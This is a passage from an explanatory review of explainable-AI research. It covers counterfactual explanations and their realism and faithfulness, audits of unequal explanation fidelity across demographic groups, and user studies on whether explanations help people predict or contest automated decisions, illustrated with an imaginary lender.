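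The distance also ignores causal links between features. It treats income and savings as independent, but if Ana earns 3 more she may save 0.5 of it, which already brings her total to 50. Advising her to earn 4 more is then excessive. In other cases the recommended increase could be too small, for instance if someone has to spend their savings on a course to get the better-paid job. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera address this by tracing how one change leads to others. As Altmeyer and colleagues note, the method assumes knowledge of the causal graph, which shows which features affect which.

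Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out. They doubt that a company could work out how age, pregnancies and body mass index depend on each other and explain this to a patient. They also point out that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and mistakes don't spread from one feature to the next. If a clerk typed 4 for Ana's savings when the true figure was 6, correcting it doesn't change her income, and from the answer "2 more in savings" she knows exactly which figure to check. This defence works when someone is contesting a decision, but not when they are planning a change in their life, because an answer that ignores causes is then at best a rough target.

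### When a valid counterfactual is unrepresentative

Altmeyer and colleagues also question whether a valid counterfactual shows what the model has learned. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for images that the network classifies with confidence, produced what looked like a trick image. REVISE, which uses a separate model of what real digits look like, produced a much more convincing 7. The network classified all three as a 7 with high probability. All three are equally valid and have perfect fidelity, so neither measure helps to choose between them.

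Altmeyer and colleagues therefore propose another standard. They call a counterfactual x′ plausible if it could be a typical real member of the wanted class y⁺, and faithful if it could be a typical member of that class as the model has learned it:

x′ ∼ p_θ(x | y⁺)

Here θ are the model's parameters, and p_θ(x | y⁺) is the distribution of inputs that the model associates with the class, where the most typical inputs are the most likely. Faithful and plausible examples look alike if the model has learned the class well, but a faithful example should look strange if the model has learned something strange.

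A classifier does not normally come with examples of each class as it has learned it, so Altmeyer and colleagues generate them. A network gives each class a raw score before turning the scores into probabilities. Altmeyer and colleagues define an input's energy as minus the raw score for the wanted class, so an input with a high score has low energy. They start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. The resulting inputs are samples of the class as the model has learned it. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real training records in the wanted class.

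Their method, ECCCo, extends the search of Wachter and colleagues. It minimises a sum of four terms:

classification error + λ₁ × distance + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × uncertainty

The energy term pulls the answer towards inputs that are typical for the model. The uncertainty term uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted class with the set of all classes that are reasonable for an input, given a chosen error rate. ECCCo penalises an answer when its set contains more than one class.

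The table gives Altmeyer and colleagues' results for two of their eight datasets, one on Californian house prices and the other on borrowers' financial distress. "Ordinary" networks only classify, while "generative" ones have also learned to produce realistic records. Each cell gives unfaithfulness first and implausibility second, and lower is better for both.

| Method | Housing, ordinary | Housing, generative | Credit, ordinary |
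|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 / 1.13 | 1.71 / 0.99 | 4.10 / 0.95 |
| REVISE | 3.96 / 0.58 | 1.39 / 0.59 | 4.09 / 0.63 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 / 1.94 | 1.40 / 0.69 | 3.84 / 2.13 |

With the generative networks, ECCCo improved on the original search in both respects, and REVISE did about equally well. With the ordinary networks, the two aims conflict. On the credit data, ECCCo's answers were 6% closer to the model's own examples than the original search's, but more than twice as far from real records. Altmeyer and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, because a realistic example would hide a model's failure to learn what real records look like. REVISE's answers were the most realistic in all three columns, but part of that realism came from the separate model that guided the search.

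This is a good argument against judging counterfactuals by how natural they look. The evidence that ECCCo solves the problem is weaker. ECCCo minimises energy, and the unfaithfulness score uses samples generated by minimising energy, so the test favours it. On the digits, its advantage over the original search was tiny for an ordinary network (0.243 against 0.247). The score also requires gradients, so it can't be computed for decision trees or by outsiders who can only submit queries.

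It also isn't obvious that an applicant should want an example that is faithful in this sense. Suppose most people the lender approves have incomes around 45 and savings around 10. An example like that would show Ana a typical approved applicant, but not that 2 more in savings would be enough. It would be worse for Ben, because it wouldn't reveal the pocket he is in. The answer that he needs to earn 2 more accurately describes the rule that rejected him, but it could score badly on both measures because it is on the very edge of the approved region. The new standard measures how well an example represents the class as the model has learned it, but Ben wants to know about one boundary.

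Another way to guarantee realism is to use a real person's record. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, take the nearest training record with a different label from the one the model predicted for the query. Because that label comes from the data, the model itself may not classify the record that way. They also vary the explanation with the kind of uncertainty. Where the classes overlap, as they do near Ana, they give a counterfactual, since a different outcome is close by. Where the classes are well separated, they list the most important features instead. Where the model has seen too little data, they withhold the explanation. Ben might therefore get no explanation if the lender has few records of people like him, which avoids giving him an unreliable one but leaves him no better off.

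### Small changes to images

Counterfactuals are most likely to be valid but uninformative for images, because a classifier's decision can depend on thousands of pixels at once. Changes too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a picture as something else. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such an adversarial perturbation is "a counterfactual by a different name". They conclude that a counterfactual must be a possible picture as well as close to the original, and that nobody should rely on the method for images until researchers can describe what makes an image realistic.

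Later methods use image generators to keep the changed picture realistic. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that realism isn't enough. A classifier's output can have small local quirks even among realistic pictures, and a search for the smallest change is likely to find one. The decision then flips for a reason that has little to do with how the classifier usually works.

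Their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, trains a surrogate copy of the classifier that responds less abruptly to small changes in the input. It uses the surrogate to choose a search direction, but stops only when the original classifier changes its decision. An explainer could similarly use a surrogate tree to find Ana a starting point, then check the result against the original model.

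In one experiment, Bender and colleagues added a mark like a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that a smile classifier learned to rely on it. They compared their method with three others. To see whether a change exploited a quirk of the classifier, they tested whether it also flipped the decision of a freshly trained copy. They also retrained the classifier with help from a simulated user who knew the right answers, and measured how many of its errors on untainted data disappeared.

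| Method | Decisions flipped | Share of flips that also worked on a copy | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.25% |
| Smooth Counterfactual Explorer | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME scores well on validity, but barely one in eight of its valid counterfactuals worked on the copy, and they were almost useless for repairing the classifier. The test on copies probably favors the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, because it searches with a copy. The repair results are better evidence, since they depend on whether the images exposed the real fault. On a classifier of blond hair, the method found that adding a beard could change the decision, as could darkening the hair, which suggests that the classifier was partly judging whether the person was a man.

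Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) present DiDAE in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. The method breaks an image into components such as rail tracks or graffiti. It then pushes one component to the limit of what occurs in real images, rather than searching for the smallest change, and runs the classifier on the edited image. When DiDAE ranks components by influence, it counts an edit only if the classifier's decision changes and a second check confirms that the intended component changed.

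They applied this to a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. The most prominent component in the dataset represented trains in general, which doesn't help tell the two apart. Ranking the components by confirmed flips identified rail tracks, with 40 flips, and graffiti, which other researchers had already reported as a misleading cue. Retraining the classifier to ignore the tracks raised its average accuracy across groups of images from 96.4% to 97.2%. A person still had to look at the pictures to decide what each component meant. For example, the component automatically named "bin" altered the body of the car.

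On a synthetic test with coloured squares, DiDAE produced about 48 counterfactuals a second, while the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer needed about 50 seconds for each one. The slower method repaired the classifier better on that test, removing 90.6% of its errors, compared with 77.0% for DiDAE. But DiDAE's speed makes it practical to look for patterns across many cases, which can reveal what a single counterfactual leaves out.

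The same would work for the lender. Each of the 30 applicants whom only the exception excludes has a valid counterfactual with an income of 30, whatever they earn now. Savings of 15 would also work for those with an income of at least 20. These look like personal targets to Ben. Anyone who saw all 30 explanations would notice the same two numbers recurring and could work out the exception from them. Ben has only his own explanation, so a regulator or a campaign group would have to collect the rest. Wachter and colleagues expect statistics on large numbers of decisions to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions do.

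## An audit of whom simplified explanations describe worst

Ben cannot tell whether other people get better explanations than he does, but someone who tests a surrogate on many records can. Edwards and Veale knew of no such tests in 2017. In 2022, Balagopalan and colleagues audited four explanation methods to see whether fidelity differs between men and women and between racial groups.

### Measuring unequal fidelity

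Suppose that 800 of the imaginary lender's 1,000 applicants are under 65 and 200 are older. Suppose also that 24 of the 30 applicants whom only the exception excludes are in the older group, since retired people often have low incomes and high savings. The surrogate that leaves out the exception is wrong only about those 30, so its fidelity is 97% overall, 99.25% for younger applicants and 88% for older ones.

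Balagopalan and colleagues summarise such differences with two numbers. The "maximum fidelity gap from average", or shortfall for short, is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group:

shortfall = max over groups j of (F − Fⱼ)

The "mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups", or gap for short, is the average difference between one group and another:

gap = 2/(G(G − 1)) × sum over all pairs of groups j and k of |Fⱼ − Fₖ|

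F is the fidelity for everyone, Fⱼ is the fidelity for group j, and G is the number of groups. For the lender, the shortfall is 97 − 88 = 9 percentage points, and the gap is 99.25 − 88 = 11.25 points. With two groups, the shortfall is never larger than the gap, because the overall fidelity lies between the two groups' fidelities. With five groups, the shortfall can be larger, because the gap is averaged over ten pairs and a single badly served group appears in only four of them.

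### What the audit found

The audit used four public datasets: US census records of 48,842 people (do they earn over $50,000?), 20,427 law students (will they pass the bar exam?), 21,139 intensive care patients (will they die there?) and 6,150 defendants (will they reoffend?). It compared men and women in the census and intensive care data, two racial groups among the defendants and five among the law students.

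For each dataset, Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, withholding sex or race from both models when it was the attribute being compared. They explained individual predictions with LIME and SHAP, and fitted two surrogates to the whole model: a shallow decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They tested every explanation on records kept out of the training data.

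This table gives the results for the neural networks, measured by the share of people for whom the surrogate and the network predict the same class. Each cell gives the shortfall, then the gap, in percentage points.

| Data | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
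| Reoffending | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

LIME's weighted sums suit models like logistic regression, for which the differences were mostly smaller. No shortfall there exceeded 3.7 points, and no gap exceeded 4.5.

In their summary, Balagopalan and colleagues report gaps of up to 7% between groups and shortfalls of up to 21%. The 21% is LIME's shortfall on the bar exam data. The 7% seems to come from a different score, AUROC, which measures how reliably a surrogate ranks people in one of the black box's classes above people in the other. LIME's largest gap on that score was 6.6 points, and a tree reached 8.1 on the intensive care data. But LIME's gap in simple agreement on the income data was 20.6 points, so the 7% figure understates how unequal the explanations could be.

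Men were probably the worst-served group there. With two groups, the shortfall equals the gap multiplied by the better-served group's share of the people. The shortfall (6.9) is a third of the gap (20.6), so the better-served group must make up about a third of the people, as women do in this dataset. Belonging to a minority was a poor guide to who got the worst explanation. Across the 16 combinations of dataset, black box and whole-model surrogate, the group with the lowest fidelity was the largest one in seven cases, the smallest in six and neither in three.

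SHAP's gaps were all zero when it used every feature, but this is little evidence of its quality. SHAP's scores add up to the model's output for the query by construction, and Balagopalan and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP only at the query. When they limited the explanations to fewer features, as designers often do to keep them readable, SHAP had gaps too, and LIME's gaps grew.

Testing an explanation only at the query can also miss bad advice. Such a test would score LIME's wide-neighbourhood explanation for Ben as correct because the surrogate's output counts as a refusal, even though its weights wrongly suggest that he should save more.

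Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested whether explanations identify the features that matter to a model's output. They added random noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five and measured how much the output changed. If the explanation has found the right features, the output should barely change. They compared results by sex on German credit and student performance data, and by race on reoffending data, using six explanation methods and two kinds of model.

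On this test, the groups differed significantly in 11 of 36 combinations, seven of which involved neural networks. SHAP had the most differences of any method, although it had a perfect score in the other audit. Dai and colleagues also tested how stable, repeatable and short the explanations were. Altogether, 18.5% of their 162 comparisons showed a significant difference, which is more than the 5% or so expected by chance but still a minority.

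### How a surrogate can make an unfair model look fair

A regulator might use a surrogate to check whether a model treats two groups equally. One common standard, demographic parity, requires both groups to get the favourable outcome at the same rate. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a theorem about when the surrogate gives the right answer. They write the surrogate's output for each person as the black box's output plus an error:

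E(x) = B(x) + ε

Averaging this over each group and subtracting one average from the other gives

parity gap of E − parity gap of B = mean ε in group 1 − mean ε in group 0

where the parity gap is group 1's average outcome minus group 0's. The surrogate therefore misstates the model's unfairness by exactly the difference in mean error between the groups.

Suppose the lender approves 498 of its 800 younger applicants (62.25%) and 102 of its 200 older ones (51%), a parity gap of 11.25 points. The surrogate approves all of these applicants, plus 6 younger and 24 older ones whom the lender rejected. It therefore approves 63% of each group, and its parity gap is zero. Its mean error is 0.75 points for the younger group and 12 points for the older one, a difference equal to the lender's parity gap. A regulator who examined only this surrogate, with its 97% fidelity, would conclude that the lender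 approves both groups at the same rate.

The theorem concerns signed errors, which can cancel out. If the surrogate had wrongly approved 12 older applicants and wrongly refused 12 others, its fidelity for that group would still be 88%, but its approval rate for the group would be correct. Something like this happened in the audit, where LIME's gap on the income data was 20.6 points in agreement but only 0.8 points in mean error. Unequal fidelity is a reason to distrust a fairness check that relies on a surrogate, but it doesn't prove that the check is wrong. A regulator who can query the model can avoid the problem by counting the model's own approvals.

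### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to make LIME's faithfulness more even across groups with Just Train Twice, which fits the surrogate once, finds the variants it gets wrong, and fits it again with more weight on those. With neural networks, this reduced the AUROC gaps on three of the four datasets but not on the reoffending data. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained, for instance on the income data.

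For the trees, they repeated records from the smaller groups until every group was the same size. This had no consistent effect, and it substantially widened the gap on the intensive care data with logistic regression.

Both repairs change how much each record counts but leave the surrogate as simple as before. If the lender's surrogate can draw only one straight boundary, extra weight on older applicants can move that boundary but cannot add the exception. Moving it may correct some errors about older people while creating new ones about others. Balagopalan and colleagues recognise that forcing fidelity to be equal across groups could make explanations worse for everyone. They suggest it may be better to choose the surrogate with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group, even if some inequality remains.

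### Where the gaps come from

Differences in group size explain little of the gap. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained the black boxes on equal numbers from each group, LIME's gap on the income data with a neural network was still 19.1 points.

They noticed that the gaps were largest for the black boxes with the most unequal outcomes, so they retrained two neural networks to be fairer. On the bar exam data, the tree's gap in agreement fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its AUROC gap was still 7.0. A fairer model can also be easier to imitate because its predictions barely vary. When they pushed the bar exam network close to parity, it predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, and a surrogate can match that by nearly always predicting a pass.

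Another possible cause is that other features reveal a person's group. When comparing groups by sex or race, Balagopalan and colleagues withheld that attribute from the models, but they could still predict it from the remaining features with some success. When they kept only ten intensive care features that carried almost no information about sex, the gaps in agreement shrank to 0.6 points or less, although gaps of up to 6.6 points in AUROC remained for trees.

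Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulated data to isolate some of these causes, applying the audit's two measures to LIME. Raising one group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% left the gap at about 0.2 points, provided the network did not use group membership. When the same feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups, the gap reached 27.6 points for a network that was not given group membership and 5.9 points for one that was. Withholding sex or race from a model, often done to prevent discrimination, can therefore make its explanations less equal.

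Mhasawade and colleagues found that, in the census data, working hours relate to income differently for men and women, and men's incomes are harder to predict. This fits the audit's figures, in which men seem to get less faithful explanations than women.

Errors can also enter when someone rewrites an explanation for a lay reader. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used five language models to turn SHAP scores into prose for people with unfavourable predictions. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini, a small model, presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this level of experience, so the text stated the direction of the most important feature correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

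The same happened to young employees. Relabelling them as older barely changed the error rate, so the model was reacting to their experience rather than their age. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the two most faithful models in the test, had no significant group differences in faithfulness.

But feature values cannot explain every gap. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of explaining how language models classify sentences, using pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". For all six, the quality of the explanations could differ significantly between the male and female versions, even when the models had been trained only on balanced data, so the methods themselves appear to be a source of the inequality in these pairs.

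### The effect on decisions

To estimate what unequal explanations might do, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation of it. They assumed these chances that the officer decides correctly:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

A poor explanation makes a prediction look doubtful, which hurts when the model is right and helps a little when it is wrong. The audit held average fidelity at 85% while widening the gap in fidelity between men and women. As that gap grew, the officer's accuracy also became more unequal between the two groups. By the audit's estimate, unequal explanations would lead to wrong decisions for over 200 of the more than 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year.

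That is about one applicant in 300, and even this figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The numbers for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged beer reviews with LIME's help, while those for poor explanations are the researchers' guesses. Balagopalan and colleagues say that only studies with real users could confirm the effect. Still, the simulation shows how a bad explanation could harm applicants who never see it.

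### Unusual cases, refused applicants and people who ask

The audit answers only part of the question Edwards and Veale left open, because it compared people by sex and race, and neither makes a record unusual in the way Ben's is.

Comparing groups can miss people like Ben completely. Suppose the lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and 15 men and 15 women are excluded only by the exception. The surrogate is wrong about all 30, but its fidelity is 97% for both sexes, so the shortfall and the gap are both zero.

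Eshbaugh provides more direct evidence about unusual records, from a network that predicts Californian house prices. A linear surrogate captured about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs both on ordinary data and at the high-income extreme, but only 29% at the low-income extreme. Explanations can therefore be much worse for unusual records, but they aren't always. The difference seems to depend on whether the model behaves in a more complicated way around those records. Part of the drop may also come from the measure, since the share of variation captured looks low wherever the network's outputs vary little.

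In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study of consumer lending in the United States, FinRegLab tested explanation tools on 3,000 credit card applicants whom a model would refuse. Tools that selected the features with the largest SHAP scores against the applicant did well on both simple and complex models. Tools that used LIME, or ranked SHAP scores by size regardless of direction, did well only on simple ones. Neither FinRegLab nor Van den Bulck and colleagues compared refused applicants with accepted ones, so their results do not show whether refused applicants get worse explanations, as they do from the imaginary lender's surrogate.

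None of these studies examined people who had asked for an explanation. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, surveyed more than 300 publications and sorted the field into seven areas, none of which covers who asks for explanations. The public datasets that most researchers use don't record these requests, but a lender knows who asked and could compare its surrogate with its model on those people's records.

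## Experiments on what people gain from explanations of single decisions

The errors in a simplified explanation are justified only if people understand more with the explanation than without it. Edwards and Veale based their case for subject-centric explanations partly on an experiment in Berry and Broadbent's *Explanation and verbalisation in a computer assisted search task* (1987). According to Edwards and Veale, people did better at the search when the explanations were tied to their own inputs.

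Success at a search shows that people could use the information, but not that they could predict what the computer would do next. Later experiments have measured whether people like an explanation, whether they think the decision was fair and whether they can predict the model's other decisions. Explanations that do well on one of these measures often don't do well on the others.

### Whether a refusal seems fair

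Binns, Van Kleek, Veale and colleagues (2018) compared four explanation styles in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They took three from Edwards and Veale's list: sensitivity-based, case-based and demographic. They replaced performance-based explanations with "input influence", a list of scores for how much each input counted for or against the person. LIME produces explanations of this kind.

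Participants read short stories in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied them the cheapest car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight or froze their bank account. In one story, an insurer's computer turns Sarah down for its lowest premium. The case-based explanation describes Claire, a past customer of about the same age with similar driving habits, who had an accident the following year. Participants rated whether they agreed with each decision, whether they understood the process, whether the computer had considered appropriate factors, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

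There were three studies:

- In a laboratory, 19 people talked through 15 cases, three from each setting.
- Online, 325 people in five equal groups each read 12 cases. Four groups saw a single style throughout, and the fifth saw no explanations. Binns and colleagues had dropped the flight because nearly everyone in the laboratory thought it very unfair.
- Another 65 people online read about applicants whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each company using a different style.

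Among the 325 people who saw one explanation style or none, the style made little difference. The exceptions were ratings of whether the factors were appropriate and, for loans only, whether the process was fair. The fairness result only just reached statistical significance, and with so many comparisons, chance could easily produce one such result.

Among the 65 people who saw all four styles, the style affected both ratings for loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether people thought the applicant deserved the refusal. Case-based explanations consistently scored worse than sensitivity-based ones, and sometimes worse than the other two styles.

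Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see one style get used to it and focus on the details of each case, so differences between styles become obvious only when they appear side by side. People may also have firm views about which facts a lender should use, and every style mentioned the same facts. Ana will probably get one letter from one lender, so the larger study is closer to her situation, although its participants read 12 explanations in a row.

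The laboratory interviews help explain why case-based explanations did badly. Participants objected that a similar person might have failed for reasons that did not apply to the applicant. One said that a past borrower who stopped repaying might have become terminally ill. Another hoped that the decision was based on more than the one person mentioned in the explanation. By contrast, a participant approved of a loan refusal because the sensitivity-based explanation gave the applicant alternatives, such as asking for a smaller loan. One person found demographic statistics useless because nobody could act on them.

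Ben might therefore dislike a case-based explanation even if it pointed him towards the exception, because he would have to accept a comparison with strangers who defaulted.

Binns and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, with no model behind them, and deliberately left faithfulness aside. The study therefore could not test whether any explanation was true, and a sensitivity-based explanation with the wrong figures could have scored just as well. They also found that people who felt they understood the process tended to rate it as fairer, with a correlation of 0.40, so a company could have a reason to make people feel informed whether or not they are.

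Other experiments have found larger effects on perceived fairness. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes one in which feature scores and counterfactuals both made decisions seem fairer, while highlighting the important features without scores did not. Higher fairness ratings are an improvement only if the decisions are fair. Explanations can also help people find unfairness. In another study in the survey, people detected bias with 88.9% accuracy, though they were worse at describing it.

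### Predicting the next decision

In a more demanding test, people predict what the model will decide in new cases. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) used an imaginary app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app bases its estimate on the units of alcohol the person drank, how long they spent drinking, their weight, their sex and whether their stomach was full.

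The 127 participants first judged 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each. One group also saw a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, for instance that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The third saw only a description of the result. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The table gives accuracy across both rounds and total scores on two questionnaires.

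| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People made significantly more correct predictions with counterfactuals than with descriptions, but the difference was less than two answers in 40. They were not significantly more accurate with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, but found the counterfactuals much more satisfying and trustworthy. A comparison of these last two styles based only on user ratings would therefore show a large difference, although the evidence that counterfactuals improve understanding more is weak.

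All three groups found sex and stomach fullness easier than the numerical features. Between the first and second rounds, they improved on those two features but not on weight, drinking time or units. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters more than whether a feature is numerical. Ana's income and savings are numerical and have many possible values, so they are the harder kind of feature. Telling her that she needs 2,000 euros more in savings gives her a precise target, but she may struggle to predict the lender's decision about someone else.

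In two experiments on insulin advice, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021, *Evaluating XAI*) asked people without diabetes to imagine they had it. A computer advised a higher or lower dose than usual. Some participants saw rules, for example that the computer advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose if it had been above 30. Others saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had proved correct. A third group saw no explanation.

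In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations and then predicted the advice in 30 new ones. Rules helped them identify which factor had decided the advice, but neither style of explanation significantly improved their predictions. Each group had only 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Warren and colleagues found. People also identified the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time without any explanation, compared with 33% by guessing, so the task left limited room for improvement.

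Explanations may help most when a model does something people don't expect. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) reports that people in an experiment usually assumed an image classifier would be right. Explanations raised the estimated match between their predictions and the classifier's output from 33% to 47% where the classifier was wrong, while the match went from 86% to 83% where it was right. Average accuracy can hide such a gain if most cases are ordinary. An applicant would need help to predict a surprise like the lender's exception.

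Explanations can also show what doesn't matter. Mertes and colleagues used their document classifier to test "alterfactual" explanations, which change an irrelevant feature as much as possible to show that the decision stays the same. For example, moving a document's date by centuries never makes the classifier call it a forgery. The 113 participants saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both or neither. They predicted the classifier's decisions and rated each feature's relevance. Alterfactuals improved people's understanding and conveyed different aspects of the classifier than counterfactuals did. An alterfactual could show an applicant directly that age made no difference, which a counterfactual about income doesn't settle.

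Counterfactuals can also give a range of values instead of a single one. A savings range of 14.5 to 15 would have warned the cautious applicant, whose target was 14.5, against saving 16 and falling under the exception.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested ranges with 236 people and a model that predicts house prices. Participants saw feature scores, single-point counterfactuals, ranges or no explanation. In the first round, they also saw the model's prediction and estimated the real price. Only those with ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. In the second round, participants no longer saw the prediction or explanation and had to estimate both the price and the model's prediction, and none of the explanation types they had seen earlier improved either estimate.

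Röber and colleagues treat the better price estimates as a sign that people understood the model. But the model's prediction was on the screen, so people may simply have moved their estimates closer to it. The final round fits this explanation: when participants could see all the facts about a house and chose between their own estimate and the model's, those who had seen ranges chose the model's more often. That was a good choice here, since people generally made larger errors on their own, but it isn't evidence that they knew how the model worked.

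### Feeling informed

People are poor judges of how much an explanation has taught them. In the first insulin experiment, participants who saw rules felt they understood the computer better than participants who saw no explanation, but they predicted its advice no better. Across all participants, how well people felt they understood the computer was practically uncorrelated with how well they predicted its advice (−0.007).

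The second insulin experiment used 45 new participants and a computer that was wrong a third of the time, which they learned from feedback in a practice round. Both styles of explanation still made participants follow the computer's advice more often than people given no explanation, including when it was wrong, but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. This is worse for a patient than an explanation that teaches nothing, because a convincing reason for the wrong dose can do harm.

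*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found a similar effect on how people judged mistakes. When a classifier misread a handwritten digit, people who were shown related examples saw the error as more correct. The examples made no reliable difference to how people judged the classifier's right answers. People could see how the classifier had gone wrong, which apparently made the mistake look reasonable.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites one study in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust without significantly improving predictions. In a study by Wang and Yin, however, counterfactuals improved predictions without reliably making people more confident. Questionnaire results, good or bad, therefore can't replace a prediction test.

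People's preferences still matter when an explanation is meant to help them act. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 20 people preferred the counterfactual closest to the original record in only 63.81% of cases. After a further study, the researchers developed a model of how people choose, which predicted their choices 84.37% of the time. Ana may prefer saving 2,000 euros to looking for a better-paid job, even if the lender's distance measure ranks the higher income as the smaller change.

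### Whether people notice a false explanation

The most direct evidence comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They showed 200 people wandering curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys occurred elsewhere by chance, so people needed the highlighted area to know where to look.

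Baer and colleagues could shift the highlight to make the explanations wrong by an exact amount. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Highlight on the deciding stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
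|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% and below, people did little better than guessing. The difference between 85% and 100% could have been chance, so we can't tell from this experiment whether small errors matter. These percentages measure where the highlight fell, so they aren't comparable to a surrogate's fidelity. Every group was given an explanation, so it is unclear whether the bad ones misled people or just didn't help.

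With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At the two lowest levels of correctness, 40% and 37% agreed. Between the best and worst explanations, participants lost almost nine-tenths of their advantage over guessing, but the share who felt they understood fell by only about a third. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so people given bad explanations could not rely on feeling confused as a warning.

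Of the 51 people who were given correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, and only 12 of those 23 described the right pattern. The other 11 had learned to predict decisions without being able to state the rule, which would make it harder to contest a decision.

People sometimes notice bad explanations. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) tested explanations of a system that recognises activities in videos. People rated the inaccurate ones as less useful and agreed with the system less often, even when its answers were right. In a study of 327 people, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a moderately accurate system, while high-fidelity ones did not.

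The difference probably arises because people can watch a video and see whether an explanation fits it, but they couldn't check explanations of the abstract curves this way. A loan model is more like the curves. Even when people notice that something is wrong, they may not know what is right, and they may reject good answers along with the bad explanation.

People also have to read an explanation to gain anything from it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, then showed them an AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation. To check whether participants were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction, including people who had passed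 an ordinary attention test. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen, and Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well. People took almost twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. An applicant who expected a loan and was refused may read even more carefully.

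Careful reading would help Ben. If the lender explained its decisions with "income + 2 × savings at least 50", he could add up his own figures, get 60 and see that the rule does not explain his refusal. But the applicant with an income of 18 and savings of 14 would get 46, which is consistent with her refusal, so she would have no reason to doubt the rule until she had saved more and run into the exception.

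## The EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on a refused phone contract

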